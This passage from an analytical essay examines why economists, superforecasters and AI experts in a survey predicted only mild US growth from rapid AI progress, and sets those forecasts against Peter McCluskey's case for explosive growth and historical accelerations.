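Politics holds up best as an explanation, because the scenario doesn't mention laws or public opinion. Governments could protect jobs, and people may insist on human doctors and teachers. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the example of medicine, where software can read images more accurately than most radiologists. A hospital that wants to rely on it must still deal with device regulations, malpractice law, insurers' payment codes and licensing boards. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that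 regulation could prevent explosive growth only if countries coordinated for a long time, but their argument is about world output. American rules could be enough to slow American growth, which is what the survey asked about.

A few forecasters worried about demand or measurement. If most of the gains go to a small number of rich people, consumers may not buy everything AI can produce. One economist added that many uses of ChatGPT involve no payment and so barely show up in GDP. Measured growth can therefore greatly understate how much an economy has changed.

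Some forecasters put a substantial probability on catastrophe. One economist saw at least a 10 percent risk of it by 2050 and entered growth of −100 percent as the 10th percentile. Including catastrophe in a forecast can lower the median as well as the bottom of the range. If someone gives catastrophe a 20 percent chance, their 50th percentile is only the 37.5th percentile of the futures without a catastrophe.

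People who forecast fast growth tend to imagine AI replacing workers, as it does in the models that give explosive growth. Most of the others expect the majority of adults to still have jobs or want them. About 23 percent of the economists expected growth of at least 5 percent in 2025–2029 under rapid progress. In that scenario, the median member of this group expects 46.6 percent of adults to be in the labor force in 2050, while the median among the other economists is 58 percent. The gap is wider among the superforecasters, at 30 and 59 percent, although only ten of them are in the fast-growth group.

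### The case against the mild forecasts

Peter McCluskey took part in the survey as a superforecaster and was shocked by how far the results were from his own view. His blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) gives his answers to equivalent questions in the sister survey, LEAP. He put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 49 percent and forecast US growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11 percent and a 90th percentile of 85 percent.

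If the economy grew 32 percent a year for twenty years, it would become about 258 times as large. Even growth at his 10th percentile would make it eight times as large over the same period.

McCluskey expects AI and robots to replace most human labor in the 2030s, whether progress up to 2030 is moderate or rapid. The supply of labor would then stop limiting growth, much as if the population were growing extremely fast. The remaining limit would be how quickly factories can build robots, and he notes that manufacturing can grow by well over 20 percent a year.

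McCluskey also rejects the comparison with electricity. Factories adopted electric motors slowly because existing companies had to reorganize. Capable AI could start new companies staffed mostly by AI, which wouldn't need to hire or retrain anyone and could drive the old ones out of business. How fast AI spreads would then depend on how capable it is, and a survey that treats the two as separate questions would not capture that link. McCluskey suspects that many participants assumed AI progress would stop around 2030 and so avoided making strange forecasts for later years.

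He disagrees with the others much less about growth before 2030. His median date for AI's effects on the whole economy to become obvious is early 2030.

His point about new companies is strongest in industries that anyone can enter, such as software, consulting and online retail. A hospital run by AI would still need a license, and a school would still need parents willing to send their children there. Health care, education and government are large parts of the economy where a new company can't simply undercut the old ones. The model's bottlenecks could remain there even if AI took over everything else.

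If the economy grew 32 percent a year, it would use about eight times as much energy in 2050 as in 2030, even if it needed only 1/32 as much energy per dollar of output. Robots that build power stations could make this possible, but it is a lot of construction for twenty years.

Some participants did think beyond 2030 in their written explanations. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every case, but thought natural resources, politics and how much people can consume would limit sustainable growth to around 20 percent. Another saw a substantial chance of an AI takeoff between 2030 and 2050 and entered 20 percent growth for the best case, but thought that numbers become almost meaningless in such a world. McCluskey objects that treating the numbers as meaningless gives up on the question just where it becomes important.

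One detail in McCluskey's post weakens the theory that the boom will be over by the late 2040s. He says LEAP's question covered average growth over the whole period from 2030 to 2050, which would include any boom in the 2030s. If he is right, forecasters who expected a boom then should have given high answers. But under rapid progress, the median economist gave 4 percent and the median AI expert gave 6 percent.

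### Anchoring on past growth

People who estimate a number often stay close to one they have just seen. The Chicago Fed survey placed a graph of past growth next to the question about future growth, and McCluskey thinks many respondents relied too heavily on the graph. Superforecasters did cite historical trends as their main reason, more than any other group.

The question about AI progress also included the average probabilities from an earlier panel of experts, which were 29.8 percent for slow progress, 47.9 percent for moderate and 22.3 percent for rapid. The economists' average for moderate progress was almost the same, at 47.4 percent, but their average for rapid progress was only 14.0 percent, so they didn't simply copy the panel's numbers.

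Comparing answers across the survey's questions gives some indirect evidence that the economists may have anchored on a familiar trend. US growth has a long, fairly stable history, and their overall forecast of 2.5 percent is close to the latest value of 2.4 percent. The use of generative AI at work has almost no history, and the same economists forecast an 18-fold increase under rapid progress, from 3.35 percent of hours to 62 percent. Sensible forecasters might also answer this way, since stable series usually stay stable. Showing the graph to a random half of the respondents would help to distinguish anchoring from sensible forecasting.

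The consistency checks may also have lowered the forecasts. Karger and colleagues flagged any central growth forecast above 30 percent as a possible typing error and invited the expert to review it, though participants were free to keep such answers. McCluskey's 32 percent would have triggered this check. But for the late 2040s under rapid progress, the whole process of review and filtering lowered the superforecasters' median only from 4.5 to 4.0 percent and the AI experts' from 5.4 to 5.3 percent, which is too little to explain why the medians are so far below 30 percent.

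### Who was missing

Only 30 of about 2,200 people on the list of AI industry staff (1.4 percent) completed the survey. McCluskey suspects that those who see the largest effects of AI were too busy to spend a day on it. In the survey of Anthropic's own staff, the answers imply growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, which supports the idea that many people in the industry have more dramatic expectations. But a model produced that figure from their answers, and some of them might have answered 5 percent if asked directly for a growth rate.

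The absence of some AI company staff from the survey can't explain the mild forecasts of the other groups. Most of the invited superforecasters took part, and their median forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress was even lower than the AI experts'. The public's median was also lower than the experts'.

The economists' answers also suggest that recruiting more people who expect fast AI progress would change the result only a little, because most economists who take rapid progress seriously don't expect it to produce explosive growth. Those who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected growth of 4.0 percent in the late 2040s if it happens, compared with 3.3 percent among the rest. For 2025–2029, they expected slightly lower growth than the rest, at 3.3 percent compared with 3.5 percent.

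### What past accelerations suggest

History supports both mild and explosive growth forecasts, depending on how much of it a forecaster uses. Since the Second World War, new technologies have changed American growth by a percentage point or less, and even the computer boom of the late 1990s soon faded. A forecaster who starts from this record will consider even 5 percent growth a bold prediction.

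World growth has accelerated greatly over many centuries. Erdil and Besiroglu explain this with the same feedback that drives their models. Better technology allowed the population to grow, and more people had more ideas, which improved technology further. The feedback stopped in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children and extra output no longer produced extra people. In their account, AI workers would restore the feedback. The explanation fits the broad pattern, but the data for the distant past are poor, and economists who think institutions drive growth explain the same history differently.

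Forecasting records don't settle the question either. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, and no living economist has forecast an acceleration as large as the Industrial Revolution. The explosive models have made few predictions that can be checked yet, and GATE's default result for 2027 looks certain to be wrong. A mild forecast for 2027 will probably be right, but that will be weak evidence about the 2040s, because McCluskey doesn't expect obvious effects on the economy by 2027 either.
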